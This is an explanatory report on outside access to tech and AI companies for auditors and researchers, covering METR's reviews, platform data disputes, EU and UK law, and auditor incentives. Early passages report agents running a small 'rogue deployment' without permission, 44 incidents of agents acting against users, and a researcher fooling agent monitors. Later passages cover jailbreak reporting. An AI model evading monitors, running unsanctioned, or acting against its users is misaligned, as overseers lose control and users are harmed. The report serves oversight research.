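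Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. But an extension requires both sides to agree, so METR has no right to one. In October, Abdullahi's *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (2026) reported that METR researchers were getting the same level of access to internal systems as employees. Begeek's *Anthropic laisse des chercheurs regarder dans les coulisses de ses IA* (2026) reported that there were six researchers and that they could publish their conclusions freely, with limited exceptions for sensitive information.

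A company's right to redact a review does not always prevent the reviewer from disagreeing with the company. Anthropic could redact METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing information. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but wrote in the review's summary that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

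Companies have also given METR access without a single incident to explain. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used the models internally. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

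METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a summary for its supporters, describes a test that required Anthropic's cooperation. A METR researcher spent weeks inside the company, acting as a misbehaving model to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Because current models do much of their planning in writing, METR judged that the monitors would be very hard for them to defeat.

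The project assessed companies at a point in time instead of one model at its release. This suits the risk better, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release. But the evidence still depended partly on what the companies chose to share. METR drew on public documents, its own tests and private reports from the companies to document 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A company that looks harder for such incidents and reports them more openly will seem to have more, so the total can't show how common they are or which company has the fewest.

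### Data that a platform supplies

Social media researchers had run into similar problems years earlier. Social Science One, a partnership that two American academics set up with Facebook in 2018, gave approved researchers data on the links people shared and viewed on the platform. Facebook prepared the dataset and described it as covering all its users. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the dataset's figures did not match a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content.

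Facebook then admitted that the dataset left out about half of its American users, those who had not engaged with enough political pages for Facebook to estimate their political leaning. The company apologised and blamed a technical error. The data had been available for more than a year by then, and researchers had to reconsider work based on it.

An omission like this is worse than losing a random half of the data, because the missing users differ from the others in the trait that many researchers wanted to study. Suppose 20% of politically active users and 4% of everyone else click on a misleading political story. If the groups are equal in size, the true rate is 12%, but a dataset with only the first group would show 20%. A larger sample with the same omission would still give the wrong rate, but with a smaller margin of error.

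Giglietto found the error because Facebook had happened to publish figures from another source. Wijk and colleagues could test their transcripts because they also had the message board. An auditor who receives only one dataset cannot check it this way, however large it is. Companies could make these checks easier by giving auditors two separately produced records of the same activity.

The other dispute concerned a change to the product. For a set of studies of the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics who took no payment from the company and had the final say over the content of the main papers. Meta's staff handled the users' raw data. In one experiment, which *Science* published in 2023, the researchers gave some users a chronological feed for three months and compared them with users who kept Facebook's usual algorithm. The chronological group saw more content from untrustworthy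 sources, but the change had no significant effect on political polarisation.

In 2024 Chhandak Bagchi and his co-authors objected in the same journal that the experiment had not tested Facebook's usual algorithm. Around the election, Meta had made temporary emergency changes to reduce the spread of misinformation, and these affected the comparison group. Readers could therefore conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does, although the experiment had tested an unusually cautious version. The original researchers replied that their paper had warned the results might differ at other times.

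The experiment remains a fair comparison of the two feeds that people received in those months. But Bagchi and his co-authors are right that it provides little evidence about the algorithm Facebook used before and after, and a general warning about timing is a poor substitute for a list of what changed. Meta controlled the product during the study, so it could affect the result without withholding data or interfering with the papers. An agreement for such a study could require the company to record every relevant change and give the researchers the dates.

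Michael Wagner, an American academic who observed the project as an independent rapporteur, judged the research rigorous and trustworthy. He still advised against using the collaboration as a model, and described its terms as "independence by permission". Meta's staff knew what data existed and how the systems worked, but the outside academics could not always know what to ask for.

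## Access without the company's permission

Outsiders have two ways around what Wagner called "independence by permission". They can test a product using only what ordinary users can see, or they can use a statutory access right, which is a legal power to obtain data, documents or model access without the company's consent. Outside tests are quick and cheap, but they often break the company's terms of use. Outsiders can get internal records through a statutory right, but the process is slow. The European Union's right to platforms' non-public data took effect in October 2025, and almost a year later no researcher had received any data under it.

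### Test accounts, scraping and donated data

| Method | How it works | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | Researchers pose as users and vary one trait at a time | Whether a system treats similar users differently, and whether a safeguard can fail | How often real users meet the failure |
| Scraping | Software copies public pages in bulk | What people publish and how it changes | Private messages, deleted posts, and who saw what |
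| Data donation | Volunteers install a tool or hand over their own records | What real people saw | People unlike the volunteers |

Test accounts can help show what causes a site to treat users differently. If two accounts differ only in the user's stated sex, and a hiring site repeatedly shows them different jobs, the site is probably responding to the stated sex. Test accounts can also reveal a gap in a safeguard, as they did with Instagram and Grok, but they can't show how many people the gap has harmed.

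ChatGPT users can download their conversations and donate them to researchers, who could then measure how often the chatbot's safeguards failed in real use. But people who have discussed suicide with a chatbot are probably among the least likely to share the transcript, so the sample could miss the most serious failures.

Each method has its own legal risk. Test accounts usually break rules against false identities, and scraping breaks rules against automated collection. Donated records may contain information about people who never agreed to take part.

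### From prosecution to lawsuits

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 American law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. It was once unclear whether this covered breaking a website's terms, so American researchers had to worry that doing so could lead to prison. In 2016 Christian Sandvig of the University of Michigan and several other researchers challenged the law in court. Some of them wanted to test hiring sites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers, which the sites' terms forbade.

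In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington, John Bates, ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* that breaking a site's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act. Because this made the planned research lawful under the Act, he dismissed the case as moot. A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, but in 2021 the Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States*. It did not settle whether a contract alone can make access unauthorised. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors that creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites was not enough to justify charges, though a future administration could withdraw that policy.

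Companies can still sue researchers or shut them out. In 2020 Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University built Ad Observer, a browser extension that copied the ads its volunteers saw on Facebook and Facebook's explanation of why they saw them. Facebook's public archive of political ads left out much of the targeting information. By that October, more than 6,500 people had installed the extension. Facebook demanded that month that the researchers stop and delete their data, but they refused.

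In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts and cut off their access to its archive and research tools. According to Edelson, this also cut off more than two dozen other researchers and journalists who got data through the project, the Ad Observatory. Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had not consented, and that its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required it to act. The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names were already public. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had reviewed the code and found it did not collect users' personal posts or information about their friends. Two days after the shutdown, the FTC told Facebook that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

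Facebook's concern was reasonable in general, since a badly designed extension could copy friends' posts. But it had weak grounds for concern about this tool, and it had misdescribed its legal duty. It could still lawfully close the accounts, and the FTC's letter did not restore them.

In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that had reported on hate speech on the platform. X alleged that CCDH had scraped posts in breach of X's terms and had used another organisation's login to a social media analysis service. It claimed to have lost tens of millions of dollars in advertising. In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case under a California law against suits that punish people for speaking on public matters, writing that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech." X appealed the ruling.

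CCDH won at that stage, but a researcher who can't afford lawyers might not risk a similar lawsuit. In November 2023 Reuters reported on a survey in which researchers said they had cancelled, suspended or redirected more than 100 studies of X. Many respondents feared being sued, but the main reason was X's restrictions on access to its data. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, traces those restrictions to 2023, when X ended free access for academic researchers. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts.

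### Safe harbours and flaw reports

AI companies' terms create similar risks, because testing a safeguard often means trying to break it. After the illustrator Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of film stills, Midjourney banned his account. A company's software cannot always distinguish a researcher looking for failures from someone exploiting them.

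*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a March 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 22 co-authors, including Southen, proposed that companies make two promises to researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for the testing. A university or another trusted body could approve researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals from researchers the company had suspended.

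Abusers could call themselves researchers, but the legal promise can exclude anyone who harms users or hides a discovery. The promise about accounts is harder to keep, since a company has to decide within minutes whether to stop a suspicious user. Neither promise gives researchers more access than customers have. A company can also withdraw a voluntary promise, so researchers still depend on its permission unless the safe harbour is backed by law.

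A tester who finds a problem also needs someone to tell. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough* (Longpre, 2025) reports that testers commonly tell nobody, email one company, or post the discovery on social media. Ordinary software security has better arrangements, with companies running programmes through which they receive reports, promise not to sue, and pay rewards. Google alone paid researchers $12 million in one year. These programmes mostly cover conventional flaws such as stolen passwords or injected code, so a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice in one language would usually fall outside them.

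Longpre and a group of experts from universities, companies and civil society proposed a standard report form that would let a company quickly reproduce a flaw and judge its urgency. A shared system would pass each report to everyone who might need to act on it, because AI flaws often spread across products. A jailbreak, a prompt that defeats a model's safety training, may work on models from several companies, and the businesses that build on those models would also need to know.

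Companies have adopted parts of these proposals:

- OpenAI widened its existing legal protection for security researchers to cover academic research on model safety, after seeing a draft of the 2024 paper.
- Anthropic began offering up to $15,000 in August 2024 for jailbreaks that work across many dangerous topics, at first only to invited researchers.
- HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. It protects researchers only where a company adopts it.

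Longpre described the OpenAI and Anthropic reward programmes as a start. The programmes pay for a narrow set of flaws that the companies already want to find, and may not cover bias or poor advice to a distressed user. The shared reporting system is the most useful missing part, because no company can build it alone.

### How Article 40 works

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers rights that do not depend on a company's consent. Its strictest duties apply to very large online platforms and search engines, defined as those with monthly users equal to at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

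Article 40 has separate rules for public and non-public data. For public data, such as posts that anyone can see, researchers apply directly to the platform. They must be independent of commercial interests and protect the data, but they can work for a non-profit group instead of a university. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* describes inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data in this route's first year.

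Non-public data might include records of what users saw, reports of harmful content, or the results of a platform's experiments on its own design. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researcher applies through an EU portal. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, the Irish regulator's guide, applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must show that they can keep the data secure and that they need it to study systemic risks in the EU, meaning broad harms such as illegal content or damage to elections, or measures against those risks. They must also promise to publish the results free of charge.
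2. A national regulator vets the application. The regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the decision, and for most platforms that is Coimisiún na Meán. Researchers can apply through their own country's regulator, but it gives only an opinion.
3. If the application succeeds, the regulator sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. Ireland's Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), an updated text of the statute, states that the platform "shall provide access" once this happens.
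4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. The two sides can also go to mediation. A platform that thinks the researcher is entitled to nothing may have to challenge the request in the Irish courts, according to the law firm Matheson.
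5. The researcher gets access on the regulator's conditions, which may require working on a secure system instead of receiving a copy.

These rules exclude many of the outsiders who have found failures in AI systems. A newsroom such as Lighthouse Reports is not a research organisation, so its journalists could not apply alone. Researchers outside the EU can apply if they study risks there.

### Forty-nine applications

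Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi, who work at Dutch universities, applied with a colleague on October 28, 2025, the day the portal opened. They wanted to know whether paid influencers and live streams on TikTok had unfairly promoted candidates in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for posts that TikTok's research tool did not reliably supply and for non-public data, including reported content and internal moderation guidelines.

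The Irish regulator rejected the application on February 19, 2026, after about 80 working days. The application had failed five of seven conditions (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026, *If at first you don't succeed*). The team had not proved its academic status, because it submitted documents in a language the regulator does not accept. The regulator also found that the team had not adequately demonstrated its independence, its security, its need for the data, or how it would publish results without exposing personal information.

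Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame. They treated the process like a grant application, but it is a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. They also applied before the regulators had published much of their guidance. They still support strict safeguards for data this sensitive.

TikTok was not involved in that refusal. Even without a company veto, the researchers had to meet a demanding legal standard that their universities were not prepared for. The Irish regulator is also a bottleneck, because so many platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

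By May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media, and the topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features. Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reported that nobody had yet obtained data. In mid-September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said in a conference talk that regulators had still approved no request for non-public data, according to notes in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

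Weller also noted that researchers must explain why they need particular data but often have to guess what a platform records, a problem that better applications will not solve. The DSA requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but she found the catalogues superficial so far. Full catalogues would make it easier to write a precise request and harder for a platform to claim that the data does not exist.

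For most of its first year, the right of access under Article 40 produced no evidence from non-public data about harm. In the same period, journalists with ordinary accounts found within days that Grok's new limits had gaps. Article 40 may still prove useful, since new legal procedures often take time and the first approval may make later ones easier.

### Yearly audits under Article 37

Article 37 of the DSA requires each very large platform to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the DSA, including those to assess and reduce risks. The platform must give the auditor all relevant data and access to its premises, and must answer the auditor's questions. This is outside-the-box access backed by law, but the audit is a second-party audit because the platform hires the auditor.

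The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative opinion. In the last two cases, the auditor also recommends changes. The platform then has a month to report how it will make them or explain why it will not.

Auditors sometimes contradict the company that pays them. In its 2026 risk assessment, Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). The repeated rating is to the auditor's credit but also shows the limit of its power, because an auditor can record a breach but only the Commission can order the platform to end it.

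Scott and Jahangir add that these documents measure each company against the DSA's list of risks and do not address whether it is keeping users safe. TikTok, for example, reported that it labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in the year to March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. Without the total number of AI-generated videos on the platform, nobody can tell whether it caught nearly all of them or only a small part. X acknowledged that AI makes sexual images of real people cheaper to produce. However, it mostly discussed images made elsewhere, even though the Commission was investigating X's chatbot, Grok, over such images.

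### The fine on X

On December 5, 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first penalty under the DSA. X was fined €45 million for letting anyone buy the blue tick that had once marked a verified identity, and €35 million for an inadequate archive of advertising. The remaining €40 million was for obstructing researchers. X's terms forbade eligible researchers to collect public data independently, including by scraping, and its application process created unnecessary barriers for them.

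X used its ban on scraping as grounds to sue the CCDH. The EU decision treated the same kind of ban as part of X's offence when X applied it to eligible researchers, so the decision gives legal support to some outside testing as well as to formal requests for data.

In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary view that Meta and TikTok, like X, made it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data. In June 2025 it had made binding a set of commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, which cover researchers' access to data.

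X had to submit a plan to correct the problems, and the Commission approved one in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). The best test of the plan will be whether X now grants researchers' applications and how long it takes. X has also asked the EU's General Court to overturn the fine. The US government announced it would join the case on X's side, as Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reported.

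American officials had called the fine an attack on American companies. Later in December 2025, the State Department announced visa bans on five Europeans, including CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed. It accused them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. Some people who study these companies now face legal risk from the US government as well as from the companies.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

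In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Weller noted that the DSA has no category for AI chatbots, but ChatGPT can search the web. The duties that come with the designation include a yearly risk assessment, an independent audit and access for researchers. They apply four months after a company is notified, which for OpenAI means around the end of 2026.

This could help outsiders learn how often ChatGPT's safeguards fail in real conversations about suicide. The DSA counts serious harm to people's physical and mental health as a systemic risk. A university could ask for totals from OpenAI's logs, or for a sample of conversations on a secure system. OpenAI might reply that many of those conversations involve no search, and a regulator or court would then have to decide whether the category covers them. Companies whose models reach people mainly through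 other businesses' products may never meet the threshold, and the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for them.

### Ofcom's demands for data

Under section 100 of Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator, Ofcom, can require companies to provide any information it needs for its work on online safety. In February 2026 it sent notices to Meta, TikTok and X asking for six kinds of information, including how many posts the companies had removed or made less visible, how many appeals users had made, and how many users had seen harmful content.

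Measuring how many people saw harmful content can give a very different result from measuring how much of it was removed. Suppose users upload 1,000 harmful posts and a platform removes 950 of them after ten views each, while the other 50 get 10,000 views each. The platform can report that it removed 95% of harmful posts, but the removed posts account for less than 2% of the harmful views. An outsider who scrapes the site later would see the remaining 50 posts but could not tell how many children had seen them.

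The companies challenged the notices in the High Court in October. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* that X called its notice the most burdensome it had received from any regulator, and that Meta said the request, which covered seven of its services, had no clearly defined purpose. TikTok argued that Ofcom had bypassed a separate system for transparency reports, which has its own safeguards. Ofcom replied that it needed the data to judge whether the new rules were working, and that it had already narrowed its request.

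The court ruled for Ofcom on October 30. The Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) explains two of the five grounds. The judges held that the two systems have different purposes, because transparency reports are for the public while the notices are for Ofcom's own use. TikTok had also argued that Ofcom decided to build a database and then looked for a justification. The judges accepted that Ofcom may have wanted such data for some time, but found that it had kept an open mind and consulted before it acted.

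The court also rejected the argument about burden. X had said that compliance would cost it millions of pounds, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). After the ruling, Meta still said that gathering information on this scale was neither necessary nor proportionate, and TikTok said it was considering the judgment.

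Ofcom's power is faster than Article 40, but it depends on Ofcom alone to ask the right questions. The judges noted that Ofcom might not be able to publish the data lawfully, so independent researchers may never see it. A 2025 law lets British ministers create a right of access for researchers, but an expert taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face "significant barriers" (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

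### Privacy and burden

The Cambridge Analytica scandal gives platforms a strong example for their privacy argument. An academic at Cambridge University used a personality quiz to collect data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never taken the quiz, and passed the data to a political consultancy. During the debate over Article 40, platforms warned that researchers would handle sensitive data carelessly, and wanted to hold the researchers responsible for any misuse. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell such data.

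Her reply exposes an inconsistency, but it does not show that the data is safe with researchers. The conditions in Article 40 are a better answer. Applicants must explain how they will secure the data, request only what they need and comply with data protection law, and the quiz would probably have failed all three. The privacy argument is also weak against requests for totals, because Ofcom can learn how many posts a platform removed without learning who wrote them.

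The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that companies fear the burden of "fishing expeditions", broad requests without a clear research question. Researchers answer that if they must specify everything in advance, they cannot discover risks nobody has thought of yet. Both concerns are legitimate, and a regulator could address them by approving a small sample first, and the full dataset only if the sample shows something worth studying. This would reduce the platform's burden and still let researchers find out what the data contains.

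Strict privacy rules also make the findings harder to check. Goanta and Iamnitchi point out that a team with access usually cannot share the data with other researchers, including a journal's peer reviewers. A second team would have to apply separately and wait for the regulator to decide.

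## Who chooses and pays the auditor

A law can give auditors full access to a company and still let the company choose and pay them, as Article 37 of the Digital Services Act does. An auditor who wants the job again next year then has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks them to be.

### When leniency pays

Suppose an auditor finds a breach. If the auditor reports it, there is a chance q that the company will hire someone else next time, which would cost the auditor future profits of V. If the auditor hides it, there is a chance p that someone will find out, which would cost the auditor L in fines, damages and lost business. Hiding the breach pays when:

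q × V > p × L

If a client is worth $200,000 in future profits to an auditor, and honestly reporting a breach has a 50% chance of driving the client away, an honest report costs the auditor $100,000 on average. If exposure would cost the auditor $2 million, hiding the breach is more profitable when the chance of exposure is below 5%. An auditor who invents the results also saves the cost of doing the work. If that saves another $50,000, the threshold rises to 7.5%.

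The model leaves out professional pride, and some auditors report against their own interest, as FTI Consulting did when it rated Pornhub non-compliant two years in a row. It also leaves out self-deception. Brundage and colleagues note that bias towards a paying client can be unconscious, and the threat of punishment may do little to reduce a bias the auditor is unaware of.

### The Gujarat trial

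The strongest evidence on these incentives comes from factories. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a randomised trial they ran with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

Under a 1996 court ruling, highly polluting plants in the state had to hire an auditor every year. These audits were second-party by the contract test, though officials called them third-party. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. Despite these safeguards, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, because plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant.

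The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly moved about half of them to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
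4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

In the model, random assignment removed most of the cost of losing a client, and the re-checks made false readings more likely to be exposed. Higher pay alone would probably not have been enough. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor an extra 26,000 rupees, while the fee rose by only 21,000. Without re-checks, the average auditor would have earned more by taking the higher fee and still inventing the readings.

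Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made secret re-checks at plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare the two:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the legal limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

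"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors in the old system reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the dust limit, but the re-checks found that 59% did. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more breaches at plants in the new one, so the improvement came mainly from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no significant change in air pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system and drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only about three percentage points, which could be due to chance.

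The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the improvement, probably because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% over the limit. More honest audits seem to have reduced pollution only where a severe penalty was likely.

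The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this change helped. Two years is also too short to show whether the engineering colleges would eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

The state adopted random assignment for the whole scheme in 2015. Software now picks the auditor and plants pay a fixed price, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network to which the trial's researchers belong. 3ie, which helped fund the trial, attributes the change to local conditions as well as the evidence. Courts were already monitoring pollution control, citizens were active, and even the industry agreed that the old audits did not work.

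### What carries over to AI

The same conflict of interest exists in AI, where companies also choose and pay many of their auditors. The re-checks are harder to copy because Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and both teams measured the pollutant at the same place with the same methods. An audit of a hiring tool's impact ratio comes close to these conditions, because a second auditor with the same data should get the same number.

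Whether a frontier model would deceive its users is much less settled. Two competent auditors could choose different tests and honestly disagree, and the company might change the model between their visits. Paying auditors for results that match a re-check could then discourage the unusual tests most likely to find something new. A better re-check might examine whether the auditor did the promised work, kept proper records and reported every result.

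Gujarat had 34 active audit firms in the trial's second year and hundreds of plants, so random assignment was easy. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, and an auditor needs time to learn how each one works. For complex work of this kind, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

### Auditors the company hires

Companies still pay for most supposedly third-party audits of their algorithms, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). Rules in other fields often limit the share of an audit firm's income that can come from one client, typically to 10 or 15%. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier AI auditors could easily meet such a limit, because there are so few clients. A firm with no other income would need at least seven clients, each paying the same amount, to stay under 15%.

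Demand for these audits is about to grow, because six companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). Established auditors have asked for rules on who may do the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the AI auditors. An auditor at another firm argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect careful firms from cheaper, careless rivals. Both work for firms that could gain from such rules, but the Gujarat trial supports the point about price, since an honest auditor there would have struggled to compete with reports that sold for less than it cost to take the measurements.

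### Non-profits that refuse fees

An auditor that refuses payment still needs access, as METR acknowledged after its investigation at OpenAI. In the model, V is then the value of future access, which may exceed any fee for an auditor with no other way to examine frontier models.

Donors can also have an interest in the results. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit think tank that promotes outside audits of frontier AI and works on standards for them. Its staff helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*. Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, launched it publicly in January 2026. AVERI plans to run pilot audits but not to become a regular auditor. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reported that it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work.

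AVERI's donors include the AI Underwriting Company, a specialised insurer, and current and former employees of frontier AI companies, though not executives. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* adds that no donor provides a majority of the funding, and that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and two other companies have offered AVERI free use of their models. These ties are modest, and AVERI disclosed them, but they show how hard it is to work in this field without any industry support.

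An auditor can also depend on a company's technology. *Who Audits Whom* warns that if an AI auditor runs on the same model as the system it checks, both may miss the same faults. If each misses 10% of faults, 1% get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 5.5% do when the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5. METR and Redwood Research mainly used an OpenAI model to read the transcripts of OpenAI's agents, so a different source of funding would not have removed this risk.

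### Government institutes

A government institute relies on a budget and the support of its political superiors instead of a company's fees. The American institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department and tests new AI models. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre has no permanent leader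 and has stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre's annual budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that a closer connection to it could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, since a better-funded centre might do better tests and have less freedom to report them. The end of publication is the more serious problem for outsiders, because they cannot check whether anyone has softened the unpublished findings.

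In a post for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman describe another conflict of interest. The executive branch has great power over AI companies because it buys their models, controls export licences for chips and can bring competition cases. It might want a model that secretly favours its own officials, and its own testers would have little incentive to look for that bias. The post offers no evidence that such a model exists. It proposes a separate team of evaluators under Congress, though that team would still depend on politicians for its budget.

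Brundage and colleagues say Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, stands out for how much it publishes about its methods and findings, though even that is limited. But public funding does not guarantee access. Under President Biden, the American centre relied on companies to share details of their models voluntarily, so it could face the same pressure as METR.

### How a narrow audit misleads

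Audit-washing can happen even when the auditor is honest. Suppose a company has 20 safeguards and knows from its own tests that four of them fail. If an auditor picks five at random to examine, the sample has a 72% chance of including at least one that fails. If the company chooses the five, it can avoid all four. The auditor can then truthfully report that every safeguard it examined worked, and the company can advertise that it passed an independent audit.

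An audit can have a narrow scope without being deceptive. Guidehouse, for example, only had to check whether Meta met its targets for housing ads. A narrow audit becomes audit-washing when a company uses the result to suggest something the auditor never examined, such as that the ads are fair in every respect.

Changing how auditors are paid would not stop companies from controlling the scope of their audits. In Gujarat, regulations specified the pollutants to measure, the number of visits and the format of the report, so plants had little control over the scope. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors choose their own measures and be able to widen an investigation as they learn more. They also suggest that auditors record their questions and criteria for success before seeing any results.

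### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How it helps | What it does not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A company cannot replace a strict auditor with a lenient one | Bribes, careless work and a narrow scope |
| Levy-funded pool | The company no longer pays its own auditor directly | Pressure from whoever controls the pool |
| Accreditation | Bad auditors can lose the right to work | Bad audits that nobody re-checks |
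| Auditor liability | A false report becomes more expensive | Auditors too small to pay large damages |
| Published scope statement | Readers can see what the auditor left out | The omissions themselves |

Random assignment and central payment have the best evidence, but only when combined with re-checks. A levy of only 0.01% on a company with $10 billion in revenue would raise $1 million, about the minimum cost of an audit at AAL-2, the level Brundage and colleagues want leading companies to reach soon. But an industry body might run the pool too leniently, and a government might use it to reward friendly auditors. Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk, but they have less reason to care about harms their policies exclude. Brundage and colleagues don't endorse any of these models because there is so little evidence on them.

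Accreditation is weak without re-checks. Gujarat's auditors could already lose their certificates, and this did not make their audits reliable. The United States has a stronger form of accreditation for accounting. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which decides who may audit listed companies and can investigate and fine auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI.

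Liability also depends on someone discovering the false report. If damages were very high, auditors might protect themselves by writing vaguer conclusions and narrowing their audits, which would make audit-washing easier. A milder option is to make the lead auditor sign the findings, a practice that Brundage and colleagues say has improved financial audits.

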